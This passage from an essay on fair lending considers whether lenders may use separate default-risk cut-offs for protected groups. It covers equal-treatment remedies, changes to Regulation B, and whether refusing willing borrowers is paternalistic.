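If a lender refused people in the protected group but accepted people in the comparison group with the same chance of repaying, that would be racial discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Neither Act makes an exception for good intentions, and a special purpose credit programme could not be used to justify the refusals because such programmes exist to extend credit. If the lender used the same cut-off for both groups, a cut-off of 20% would give some people in the protected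 group mortgages that hurt them, while one of 34% would deny some people in the comparison group mortgages that would help them.

The lender could instead assess the causes of the extra harm directly, for instance by checking whether each applicant has enough savings to cover several missed payments. This would be lawful if the lender applied the same check to everyone. Using the expected resale price in each neighbourhood would be much riskier, because turning people away because repossessed homes nearby sold cheaply would be close to redlining.

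### Remedies that do not need a separate cut-off

A lender may make default less costly, for example with lower payments or more time to sell a house, as long as it offers the same help to every struggling borrower. The EU directive already requires lenders to make reasonable efforts of this kind, where appropriate, before they take a borrower to court. A lender may also offer cheaper loans, if people in both groups can get them on the same terms.

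Any lender may also improve its predictions, within limits. Regulation B requires lenders to keep checking that a scoring system predicts risk soundly, and they can add information such as rent payments. They cannot correct a model's errors by adding race or sex to it. Coots and colleagues found that this restriction was the obstacle at an American online lender. A lender could also lawfully run a random trial of loans just below its usual cut-off, as long as the selection ignored protected characteristics.

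Lenders can also encourage more people in A to apply, because the amended Regulation B does not treat advertising aimed at one group as discouraging another. But the same change lets lenders direct their best offers away from A. The old commentary covered "acts or practices" that could discourage applicants, while the new rule covers only statements and images. Rouzer notes that the earlier protections had stopped lenders from avoiding black communities when they placed branches or advertised. An equal-utility rule would have given lenders a reason to discourage applications from A, and Regulation B would now do less to prevent this. The Fair Housing Act, older civil rights laws and state laws still offer some protection.

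### Is it paternalistic to refuse a willing borrower?

An affordability rule can stop a loan that both the lender and the borrower want. Many people object to this as paternalistic, because it overrides the borrower's own judgement of their interests. The applicant usually knows best what the money is for and what a refusal would mean. In the credit-score example, a person who repays with probability 0.5 can expect to lose 37.5 points from a loan. But the loan is still the better choice if, without it, they couldn't fix their car and would lose their job, and that would be as bad for them as losing 50 points. The lender would not see this in its data, and the South African experiment suggests that such cases are common among people whom lenders narrowly refuse.

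However, the lender has seen thousands of similar people borrow, so it can estimate the chance of default much better than someone taking out a first loan. An applicant who believes their chance of repaying is 0.8 expects to gain 30 points. They might refuse the loan if they knew their chance was really 0.5.

This difference in knowledge is a better reason to inform applicants than to refuse them. A lender could give each applicant an estimate of their chance of repaying and explain what usually happens to people who default. That would respect the applicant's choice, but it depends on the lender being honest, and a lender that can sell the borrower's house or charge 500% interest may profit from loans that leave borrowers worse off. Default also harms people who never agreed to the loan, such as the borrower's children and other creditors. A ban is therefore easier to defend for a mortgage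 that could leave a family without its home than for a small emergency loan, especially if the applicant has no other way to get the money.

The objection is strongest against a higher cut-off for one group only. Under a common minimum standard, a lender refuses applicants because of their own income, debts and chance of repaying. Under a higher cut-off for group A, the lender would refuse someone in A a loan as too dangerous for them, while offering the same loan to someone in B with the same finances. Even if the group average supported that decision, the applicant might have family who could help with missed payments, or a house in an area where prices were rising. The applicant would have good reason to resent being refused because of what had happened to other people.
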